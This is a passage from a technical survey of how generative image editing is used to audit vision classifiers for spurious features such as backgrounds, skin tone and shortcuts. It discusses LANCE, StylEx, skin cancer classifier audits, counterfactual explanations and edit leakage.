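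The models differ most clearly in the last row, where the background was removed. OpenCLIP was almost as accurate as before, so its errors on the altered backgrounds come mostly from the new background misleading it. The diffusion classifier lost 10 points from the removal alone, which suggests that it also relies on the original background, although a blank background may be unusual enough by itself to lower a generative model's accuracy.

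Fathi and colleagues trace this to the scoring rule. The classifier adds up its prediction errors over the entire picture, so a large background can affect the score more than a small animal does. In every test with a background, the background contributed more error than the object. A classifier based on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7% when the background's texture changed, though it was a poor classifier even before the change.

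These results for CLIP all come from edited pictures. *CounterAnimal* (2024) sorts real photographs of animals by background, so neither cut-out edges nor a generator can cause the differences. CLIP models recognised the animals less accurately against the less favourable backgrounds, which indicates that the weakness exists outside edited images. However, *CounterAnimal* chose the backgrounds using a CLIP model's errors, so the size of the drop doesn't represent an average photograph. The background also may not be the only cause of the drop, since an animal in an unusual place may be further away or partly hidden.

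## Edits written in words

With a generator that accepts text, an auditor can describe an edit in a sentence, without the labelled faces needed to find a latent direction or the object outline needed to make a mask. A language model can write the sentences, so one audit can cover many attributes on ordinary photographs.

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole process in six steps:

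1. Caption the photograph. A captioning model produces, for instance, "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table".
2. Change one element. A language model rewrites the subject, the object (a marble table), the background or weather (in a busy hockey arena), an adjective (a large hockey puck) or the domain (a painting of a hockey puck). The researchers trained a small model for this on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.
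3. Reject edits that touch the label. If the new words are close in meaning to the class name, LANCE discards the caption, so a photograph labelled "dog" can't become one of a cat.
4. Invert the photograph, which means finding the noise from which the diffusion model would have generated it.
5. Generate a picture from that noise with the new caption, reusing the attention maps of the original.
6. Keep the picture only if it changed in the same way as the caption.

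### Inversion and attention injection

LANCE uses a denoising procedure that always produces the same picture from the same noise and caption. A camera photograph has no starting noise, but the denoising steps can be run approximately in reverse, from the photograph back to noise.

The approximation is poor on its own because of the way the model follows captions. At each step, it predicts the noise once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference:

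prediction = empty prediction + 7.5 × (caption prediction − empty prediction)

This also exaggerates small errors, so the picture drifts away from the photograph over 50 steps. LANCE corrects the drift with null-text inversion, which first records the path from the photograph to the noise, using little exaggeration. At every step on the way back, it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty caption until the picture returns to the recorded path.

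Even when generation starts from the right noise, changing one word of the caption can produce a very different scene. Much of the layout depends on attention maps, which the network computes at each step. A cross-attention map shows how strongly each part of the picture is affected by one word of the caption, and a self-attention map shows how strongly one part of the picture affects another. Attention injection copies these maps from a run with the old caption into the run with the new one. If "schnauzer" replaces "husky", the new word affects the same parts of the picture as the old one, so the dogs change breed but stay in front of the sled.

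For each edit, LANCE tries several settings, copying the self-attention maps for between 40% and 90% of the steps, and uses a filter to find one that worked. It tries a range because copying the maps for too many steps blocks large changes, such as a new background, while copying them for too few lets the scene's layout change.

### CLIP directional similarity

The filter compares positions in CLIP's shared space for images and texts. Each position is a list of numbers, here written E:

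ΔI = E(edited image) − E(original image)

ΔT = E(new caption) − E(old caption)

directional similarity = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| × |ΔT|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if the image moved in the same direction as the caption, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they are opposed. (The paper's formula subtracts the cosine from 1, but LANCE keeps images that score *above* a threshold, so the cosine itself seems to be meant.)

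The threshold is 0.2. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, the caption moved by (1, 0) and the image by (1, 4). The similarity would be 1/√17, or 0.24, so the image would pass even though it moved four times as far in a direction in which the caption didn't move at all. The filter is therefore better at checking whether the requested change happened than whether anything else changed. LANCE also requires the edited image to stay fairly close to the original in CLIP's space and to match the new caption better than the old one.

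### What the edits did to four classifiers

Prabhu and colleagues chose 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, such as "dog sled", "howler monkey" and "seat belt". LANCE produced 781 edited images. The researchers also tested pictures that LANCE had inverted and regenerated with the original caption, and pictures made by replacing a random word:

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Random word replaced | LANCE edit |
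|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |

The reconstructed pictures are a null edit, and they show that inversion alone did almost no harm. They can't show what happens to the object when the caption changes, which is the case where Malik and colleagues found that LANCE distorts objects. For CLIP, replacing a random word did about three quarters as much harm as the five kinds of edit, so the choice of those edits seems to have mattered much less than it did for ResNet-50.

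Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images. On a scale from 1 to 5, the images averaged 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to the edit. The raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images.

The drops in accuracy are small enough that wrong labels could explain much of them. If 5% of the images no longer show the labelled object, and a classifier would otherwise have labelled about 80% of them correctly, wrong labels alone could lower its accuracy by 4 points. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 5.85 points. In one such failure, for the class "space bar", the language model changed a typewriter into a stapler, which is not close in meaning to "space bar", and the space bar disappeared with the typewriter. Prabhu and colleagues consider failures like this too rare to matter much, but I don't think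 their figures support that.

The accuracy figures also compare two whole sets of images rather than each edited image with its original. Some classes, such as "swimming cap", produced far more usable edits than others. The edited swimming cap images were also among the hardest for the classifiers. If the original photographs in that class were hard too, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of classes in the two sets.

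To compare edit types, the researchers used matched pairs and averaged the absolute change in the correct label's score. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of domain. But raters gave background edits the lowest mark for success, 3.3, because some of these edits altered the wrong part of the picture. If that part was the object, the edit's effect wasn't due to the background.

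ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled", but its confidence dropped sharply when LANCE changed the breed, even to other popular sled dogs. It mislabelled the image when the new breed was schnauzer. A sled pulled by schnauzers is still a dog sled, so breed is a spurious feature here. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the training data contains few images of schnauzers pulling sleds.

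To find patterns across a whole class, the researchers grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups with the largest effects. Recognition of "sunglasses", for example, depended on the picture being a photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 classes when the researchers turned the photographs into paintings.

### What the accuracy drop means

LANCE never runs the tested classifier while making or selecting edits. The published algorithm lists the classifier as an input, but no step uses it. LANCE is therefore an audit, although Prabhu and colleagues describe their aim as finding images that are especially hard for a given model. The drop it reports is an average over the edits that one language model happened to write and the filters accepted.

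LANCE tests every classifier on the same images, so their results are comparable. But 5.85 points is an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst case, and a language model that tends to write different edits would produce a different figure. LANCE also can't use a classifier's scores to choose further edits, as the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does.

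CLIP is a partial exception because a CLIP model also filters the edits. An edit that CLIP doesn't detect is unlikely to pass the filter, which could make CLIP look more sensitive than the other classifiers.

### New pictures in place of edited ones

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) avoid inversion by generating new pictures of a class under a described change, such as "in the grass" or "at night", instead of editing photographs.

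The obvious way to test whether a classifier relies on the background is to prompt a diffusion model with a new one, as in "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier was right on only 2% of the pictures made from this prompt, because Stable Diffusion draws empty plates, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifier needs a table to recognise a plate.

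Vendrow and colleagues teach the diffusion model a new word for each class. They keep the model fixed and search for the list of numbers that best reproduces the class's training photographs when used as a word in "a photo of a …". On images generated with the new word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90% when the prompt described no setting, 75% when it put the plate in the grass, and 6% when it asked for empty plates. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the classifier's results confirmed that the lack of food caused the low accuracy.

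This method doesn't produce matched pairs. The plates in the grass are different from the plates in the other pictures, so an auditor can compare two averages but can't compute a flip rate. If the generator also tends to draw cheaper or smaller plates on grass, that difference becomes part of the measured effect. The auditor still has much more control over what the pictures show than with found photographs.

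Vendrow and colleagues' comparison is more careful than LANCE's in one respect, because an uneven mix of classes can't cause a drop in accuracy. They average the accuracy within each class and compare the same classes with and without the change. This matters because CLIP filters remove pictures that lack the object or the described change. The filters remove 20% of the pictures meant to show the object in the grass, but 70% of those that should also contain a person.

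In one study, researchers generated pictures for 23 changes and tested many ImageNet classifiers on them. On average, placing objects in water reduced accuracy by about as much as placing them under studio lighting. Classifiers that did better on the unchanged pictures also tended to do better on the water pictures, but their advantage was much smaller under studio lighting. Across the benchmark, accuracy on unchanged pictures was more closely tied to accuracy on new backgrounds than to accuracy under new lighting.

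### Editors that follow instructions

LANCE needs captions of the whole scene before and after the change. Newer editors take the photograph and an instruction, such as "replace the huskies with schnauzers", and return the edited picture. Because the photograph is an input, these editors don't need to invert it.

To train such an editor, developers need many examples, each with a photograph, an instruction and the correct result. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these examples. For removals, one program finds and outlines an object, and another fills in the area it covered. For additions, developers often use the same pair of pictures in reverse, so flaws in the removal carry over to the additions.

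By 2025, auditors could choose from several image editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit and Google's Nano Banana. According to *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), these editors keep changes more local and preserve structure better than GAN-based tools. They are also cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) attempted 5,079 edits with Qwen-Image-3.0 to produce training images. Of these, 4,396 succeeded, and the total cost was about 643 yuan.

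Newer editors do not always preserve the original better, however. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), newer editors that combine a language model with a diffusion model, such as OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit, returned an entirely new picture instead of an edited original in 17% of cases. InstructPix2Pix, an editor from 2023, did so in 3.4%. According to *DeContext as Defense* (2025), editors that use the photograph as context also make little use of it when an instruction transforms the whole scene. A request for a new background can be such an instruction.

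FLUX.1 Kontext also lacks a built-in setting for edit strength, as *SAEdit* (2025) points out. That makes it awkward to use with Penzel and Denzler's method, which tracks a classifier's output as an edit gradually strengthens.

An editor may also keep the scene but redraw the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested InstructPix2Pix on three collections of composed photographs of birds and cars, for which the correct outlines were available. The editor redrew the object in 75% to 81% of the edits. A vision-language model was supposed to reject these edits, but 38% to 81% of the ones it accepted had altered the object.

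Protecting the object with a mask solved this problem but revealed that many of the requested edits were missing. In one of the bird collections, the checking model reported that 92.5% of the edits had been carried out, but a detector found the requested background in only 53% of the accepted pictures. Missing edits make a classifier look robust, because if half of the pairs are unchanged, the measured average effect is about half its true size. Alavi used older editors, so these rates probably overstate the problem for current ones, but the risk remains. *SparseWAM* (2026), which edited driving scenes with FLUX.2-klein, warns that such failures can go unnoticed, and had two people inspect every image.

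Some automatic checks are more specific than a CLIP score. *SafetyPairs* (2025) has a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about what should and shouldn't have changed, which in one case caught an unwanted change to a flag. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. For a null edit, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instructs the editor to preserve the content.

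### When the editor itself changes

An audit's result depends partly on which image editor it uses. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), one vision-language model's measured sensitivity was 82.1% with Qwen-Image-Edit and 74.9% with FLUX.1 Kontext, although the broad trends were the same with both. *FREAK* (2026) reports that the same instruction can produce visibly different pictures in different editors, and sometimes in two runs of the same editor.

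This is a particular problem with closed models, because the company that runs them can alter or withdraw them, and an auditor may not learn of an alteration. New versions also come out quickly. One comparison in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) includes GPT-Image-1 and 1.5, Seedream 4.5 and 5.0, and Qwen-Image-2.0 and 2.1. A classifier may therefore seem more robust this year than last because the editor changed. Auditors can avoid this by keeping the edited images and testing both versions of the classifier on them.

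### Audits of detectors and classifiers

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) audited programs that locate vehicles in aerial photographs. They generated scenes with Google's Imagen 3 and used a multimodal model to record each scene's type, season and weather. Some of these values were rare because the generator didn't always follow its prompts, so they edited existing pictures with written instructions to add more of them. This gave 5,453 images.

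The researchers trained three kinds of detector on three collections of real photographs. All nine detectors performed worse on urban scenes than on the whole set, and seven performed worse on industrial ones. Such a consistent result probably isn't a quirk of one detector. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the urban setting, because it used groups of scenes instead of matched pairs. The urban pictures may also contain more vehicles, or vehicles that are closer together.

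Training on a few thousand more real photographs of the scene types where the detectors did poorly raised their average precision, which penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms, by up to 13.4 points. Panev and colleagues measured the gains on the generated images, so the result doesn't show how much the detectors would improve on real ones.

Generated objects can also be too easy to detect. In early tests for *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), the detector Grounding DINO relatively easily found objects that a generator had painted into street scenes. An audit that inserts pedestrians this way might overestimate how well a detector finds real ones.

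Alavi audited image classifiers using edits written in words. One classifier had learned to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where both the background and a watermark usually matched the label. Its accuracy was 91.7% when only the background was misleading, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 65.9% when both were. The audit with generated edits detected the classifier's reliance on the background but not on the watermark. The language model never proposed a watermark in that run, and none of the three editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove one anyway.

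### What doesn't get tested

Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that editing a caption may exclude changes that are hard to put into words. For instance, a classifier might rely on the noise pattern of one hospital's scanner, which an ordinary caption wouldn't mention. As with attributes that people choose, a feature also goes untested if the language model's edits never change it.

The language model's judgment of which edits are plausible also affects what gets tested. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model chose edits to driving scenes, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. It produced a usable edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes, and the other 385 went untested. Prabhu and colleagues count a purple howler monkey among LANCE's failures because real ones are never purple. That makes sense for predicting errors on real photographs,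 but a purple monkey may still be a good test of whether a classifier relies on fur colour.

The generator further limits which edits can be tested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) asked for pictures that contradict common expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and had to reject many of the results. The rejections are consistent with generators being biased towards familiar combinations, although some pictures were just ambiguous or badly drawn. This bias is a problem for an audit, because breaking familiar combinations is how an audit exposes shortcuts. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the generator's training data as well as the vision model's, the generator is more likely to fail when asked to put a cow on a beach.

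## Edits steered by the classifier under test

An audit that starts from a list of attributes can't find a shortcut that isn't on the list. To find such shortcuts, some researchers use the classifier's score to steer a generator until the image gets a different label, then ask people to compare the two versions and name what changed.

Researchers call the resulting picture a counterfactual explanation. It should look real, closely resemble the original and get a different output from the classifier. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the picture might show the same cat with larger pupils and get a lower score for "cat", even if nobody suspected that pupils mattered.

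Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, made an early version without a generator. They copied regions from a picture of another class into the original, choosing regions that pushed the classifier towards the other label. These patches often look unrealistic, and they change colour, texture and shape at once.

### An attack with one more condition

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, state the task formally. If x is the original, x′ the new image and y′ the output the auditor wants, the aim is to

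minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ being a realistic image

Without the realism condition, this is a standard adversarial attack on pixels, and the result is usually a faint pattern that means nothing to people. Restricting the search to images that a generator can produce is meant to exclude such patterns, but some remain.

Zeid and Bender steered Stable Diffusion 3 with a classifier for blond hair and checked whether each edit that flipped the classifier's answer also flipped that of a smoothed copy, trained to give the same answers but react less erratically to small changes. Only 44.4% of flips carried over to the copy when the original classifier steered the edits, compared with 86.7% when a smoothed copy did. This comparison favours the second method, because the same kind of copy both steered and graded the edits. Steering with the original classifier's gradients,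 averaged over slightly noisy versions of the picture, reached 80.0% without that advantage.

Edits meant to explain a classifier must be visible to people, unlike an attacker's edits, which benefit from being too small to see. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They started with a recommended weight of 100 on keeping edited images close to the originals, but had to lower it to 3 before the differences became perceptible.

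A change is also easier to name if it involves only one concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists this among several requirements that can conflict. The others include that a counterfactual should lie just across the decision boundary and that a set of counterfactuals should cover everything the classifier relies on.

A search constrained to exclude invisible patterns will probably miss shortcuts such as scanner noise. Some methods also suppress spurious features on purpose. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) penalises changes to them, on the grounds that such changes often don't give users a meaningful explanation. This penalty makes the method unsuitable for finding shortcuts.

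### StylEx

A generator trained only on photographs may never learn to draw the details that a classifier depends on. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a Google method that includes the classifier in the generator's training.

An encoder turns a photograph into a code, the system appends the classifier's output for that photograph, and a StyleGAN2 generator redraws the photograph from both. Besides the usual GAN objective, training penalises differences between the photograph and the redrawn version, and between the classifier's outputs for the two. If a redrawn retina loses its signs of disease, the classifier's output changes and the penalty rises, so the generator has to learn to draw those signs.

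Inside the generator, the code becomes a list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control a single visual property. A search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that move the classifier towards a chosen label:

1. Take a set of images to which the classifier gives some other label.
2. Raise and lower each coordinate in each image, and record how the score for the chosen label changes.
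3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that increases the score in both directions, and select the one with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The researchers then changed up to ten of the selected coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counted how many labels flipped. For comparison, they ran AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier, and also tried an older method that selects coordinates by how much they differ between labelled groups:

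| Classifier | Older selection method | AttFind, ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For age, the search accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and involving the classifier in training adds little. Involving it is essential for eye disease, because the generator trained without it produced only healthy retinas.

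People could also recognise the changes. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate, then picked a third animation of the same coordinate from two options. They were right at least 91% of the time for each of four classifiers. Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the age classifier's top coordinate, and for every coordinate but one, the descriptions of that coordinate had a word in common.

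When people describe an edit with the same word, it shows that they see the same change, but not that the classifier responds to it. If adding glasses also smooths the lines around the eyes, everyone may write "glasses" even though smoothing the lines changed the classifier's score.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues tested five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a system approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller, retrained version of the model that won a 2020 competition. The researchers used ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of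 the skin.

The study used a separately trained GAN for each classifier and type of image, ten in all. Each GAN receives a photograph and a target score, and must produce a realistic image that the classifier gives roughly that score. It must also turn the altered image back into something close to the original, which discourages needless changes.

An earlier version of this technique judged realism by comparing generated images with real ones that had the target score. The generator could then learn to copy anything typical of high-scoring lesions, including properties that don't affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues compared generated images with real images of any score, so the generator gains little by changing a property unless the change moves the score. They also made a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two, so any trace the generator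 leaves on every image appears in both.

The researchers kept a photograph only if the pairs for all five classifiers crossed the decision threshold and had no visible flaws. That left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical ones, or 960 pairs. Two dermatologists judged the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was malignant. They first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then listed the differences, using their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into preset terms for the remaining pairs, but still let the dermatologists add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

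Lesion darkness was the most frequent difference for every classifier. Darker lesions usually scored as more malignant, which matches how dermatologists judge them. The classifiers also responded to other medically relevant features, such as the number of colours in the lesion. Some responded to irregular pigment networks or to a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma.

The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' predictions, often in different ways. Brown spots and pinker skin pushed some classifiers towards "malignant" and others towards "benign". Hair usually appeared in the benign versions of dermoscopic images, and pronounced skin grooves in the benign versions for Scanoma and ModelDerm. These features may be somewhat informative, since hair and grooves give clues to where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots can indicate how much sun the skin has had. But a pinker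 image may just reflect the lighting or the camera's colour balance, which almost certainly shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

In clinical photographs, the malignant versions consistently had darker surrounding skin, most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators may change skin tone and lighting together, so the audit can't show which of the two the classifiers respond to.

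The researchers checked the result for pinkness without a generator, by mathematically shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The dermatologists had noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had the largest effect on DeepDerm, whose average score fell by 0.17. The number of times dermatologists note a feature is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it affects a classifier's score. The researchers had no reliable way to edit most of the other features in isolation, so they could not check those findings in the same way.

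### Why a named feature matters

Even when people agree on what an edit changed, they may not know why a classifier uses it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight tasks involving photographs of the outer eye and retina, and chest X-rays. They showed the results to a panel of medical specialists, social scientists and machine-learning engineers.

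Some findings served as controls. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for, and the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged heart.

Other attributes raised more suspicion of confounding. Thickening the eyeliner in photographs of the eye raised a classifier's score for low haemoglobin, and also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex and age. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether a classifier called it abnormal, perhaps because sicker patients are often X-rayed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more.

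Lang and colleagues stress that they did not design their method to establish causes. Changing a style coordinate causes the classifier's score to change, but this doesn't explain why the feature is associated with the disease. The panel's explanations for that association are hypotheses.

Some of these hypotheses are easy to adjust after the fact. In a classifier that predicts race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the score for "Black". High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, and Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel had expected the opposite result. It then suggested that the cause might be the relatively large share of White patients among the bedside images in this dataset. That may be right, but the panel could have explained either result, so its explanation needs a separate test.

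### Removing a suspected shortcut

Auditors who already suspect a particular shortcut can steer the generator with a classifier other than the one under test. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect the shortcut itself, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Pacemakers treat heart disease, so a diagnostic classifier could learn to identify the disease from the pacemaker.

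The FastDiME method nudges the X-ray towards "no pacemaker" at each denoising step while penalising distance from the original. From halfway through, it also compares its estimate of the finished image with the original and restores the original wherever the two differ little. This keeps the edit within a small region without a hand-drawn mask. An older method, DiME, generated a complete image at every step to work out the next nudge. FastDiME uses a quick estimate instead, which reduced the time for 1,000 faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

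To test whether the edits could measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut doesn't help predict the label. They then removed the shortcut from test images that had it and added it to those that didn't. These are the mean absolute changes in score:

| Label and planted shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
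|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grow with the strength of the planted correlation, as expected, but some are far from zero even at 50%. For pacemakers, the absolute change is almost the same at 75% and 50%, but the signed means differ more clearly. Removing a pacemaker shifted the score by an average of 0.14 at 75%, and by only 0.01 in the opposite direction at 50%. The absolute change at 50% is therefore probably a response to side effects of the edit, which a null edit would help to measure.

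The results for chest drains were less convincing. At 100%, adding a drain shifted the average score by 0.22, but removing one shifted it by only 0.04. A classifier that relies on drains should respond to both edits, so the removals may have left traces of the drains. Weng and colleagues also warn that the generator might change signs of the disease along with the shortcut. To reduce this risk, they trained the medical shortcut detectors only on images of patients with the disease.

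### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Two classifiers can also steer a generator together. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, look for images that one classifier, f, confidently assigns to a class y while another, g, doesn't:

maximise (f's confidence in y − g's confidence in y)

These methods start with Stable Diffusion's picture for a prompt such as "a photograph of a wooden spoon", then adjust the starting noise and the numbers that encode the prompt, without anyone having to describe the failure in advance.

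With CLIP as f and a conventional ImageNet classifier as g, the search produced images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon", and bars in outer space that it labelled "space bar". A picture of the separate parts of a class name was apparently enough for CLIP to assign that class.

These images are new, so they don't form matched pairs, and they show only that a failure exists. Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for real photographs of the same things and found the same errors. They also found that CLIP mislabelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as "steel arch bridge". When they edited some of these photographs until CLIP labelled them "viaduct", the arches changed shape, so CLIP seems to tell the two classes apart by the shape of the arch, not the material.

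DiG-IN can also steer edits by a single neuron inside a classifier. In one photograph of a fiddler crab, an edit that reduced a neuron's activity removed the sand but left the crab almost unchanged, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.04. The images clearly show that the neuron responds to sand. The fall in confidence is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on sand, because the neuron feeds directly into the class score, and reducing its activity would probably lower the score anyway. Replacing the sand using a mask would be a more independent test.

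### Using pretrained models

Training a generator for each classifier is slow. Each of DeGrave and colleagues' ten GANs took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. Newer methods reuse general-purpose models instead.

Zeid and Bender's method uses Stable Diffusion 3 without retraining it and works on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At this resolution, edits that changed the blond hair classifier's output also changed eye colour, which FastDiME had not revealed at a lower resolution. The researchers conclude that blue eyes are a feature correlated with blond hair. But Stable Diffusion has probably learned the same correlation, so the change in eye colour may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Editing only the eyes would show whether the classifier relies on their colour.

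In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) search for features in a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's image space. They first approximate the audited classifier with a simple formula that uses only a few of these directions. For each direction, they push an image to the most extreme value found in real images, draw the result with a pretrained generator, and run the audited classifier on it. They count a changed prediction only if the drawn image moved in the intended direction, as measured by CLIP. Because the method needs no gradients, it is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones.

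For a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, the spurious features near the top of the ranking were graffiti and rail tracks. Earlier work had reported graffiti, but rail tracks were a new finding. Editing along the tracks direction flipped the classifier's prediction on 40 images. Retraining the classifier not to rely on tracks raised its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

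### Do people name what they expect to see?

Dermatologists know that melanomas are often dark, so they may notice a darker lesion and overlook a subtler change that matters more to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns that only the classifiers use.

Blinding only partly solves this. For most of the classifiers, the dermatologists tended to agree on which image looked more malignant, so they could often guess which version was which. The preset terms may also have drawn their attention to features they had already named.

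But expectation alone can't explain all of the dermatologists' answers. On dermoscopic images, they found darker lesions in the versions that ModelDerm scored as benign, the opposite of what their training would suggest. They also listed hair, skin grooves and pinkness, which dermatologists don't commonly use to diagnose melanoma. Expectation may still have affected how often they noted each feature.

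Automatic names can also mislead. In the freight car test, software had named two of the directions "bin" and "travelling", but the image pairs showed that both changed the body of the car. "Tracks" meant a view straight down a receding track, rather than any rails in the picture. Bender and colleagues could correct these names because they had the image pairs. However, the paper's first author, who knew what the method was supposed to find, judged which directions were spurious.

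A stricter check would be to plant a shortcut and see whether people who don't know about it can name it. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar in a user study, but with other kinds of explanation. Even the experts on Lang and colleagues' panel saw some changes in the animations that they couldn't describe clearly.

When people agree on a name for the change, an auditor can test it as a prediction on photographs not used in the search. For the haemoglobin classifier, the auditor could use a mask to add eyeliner without altering the rest of the eye. If the score didn't rise, the generator had probably changed something else that the panel overlooked.

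## When an edit changes more than it should

Edits that add make-up to a face often change the hair too. Such unintended changes to other attributes are called leakage. An auditor who overlooks leakage may conclude that the classifier relies on a shortcut when an unintended change caused the shift in its output.

### Where leakage comes from

The most familiar cause of unintended changes is entanglement, in which a generator links attributes, usually because they occur together in its training data. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour, with slight variation, trained generators on these images, and then asked for a different digit in the same colour. One generator missed the right hue by an average of 14.2% of the colour scale,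 more than the distance between the colours of neighbouring digits. When the training colours were random, the error was 1.5%.

Giving random colours to 1% of the digits in the training data reduced the same generator's error to 3.9%. Another generator improved much less, from 10.7% to 8.5%, until the researchers showed it the randomly coloured digits more often during training, which reduced its error to 2.3%.

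In a text-guided editor, the words in the prompt can also link attributes. A text encoder turns each word into numbers that reflect the contexts in which it has appeared, so a prompt for a nurse may also make the person in the picture look more like a woman. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, warn of a similar problem in medicine, where free text may leave out an attribute or mix several together.

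Imperfect reconstruction adds changes that have nothing to do with the request. Xing and colleagues adapted a generator trained on one collection of chest X-rays to another collection, which came from different scanners. At first, even null edits distorted the area around the lungs. Retraining the part of the generator that converts pixels into codes and back reduced the perceptual distance between originals and null edits from 0.092 to 0.015. (This distance is a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look.)

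Leakage can also be invisible to people, like the generator traces that a worst-case attack may exploit.

### How leakage adds to the measured effect

If the effects of different attributes simply add up, then

measured effect = effect of the intended attribute + sum over leaked attributes of (how much each one changed × its effect per unit of change)

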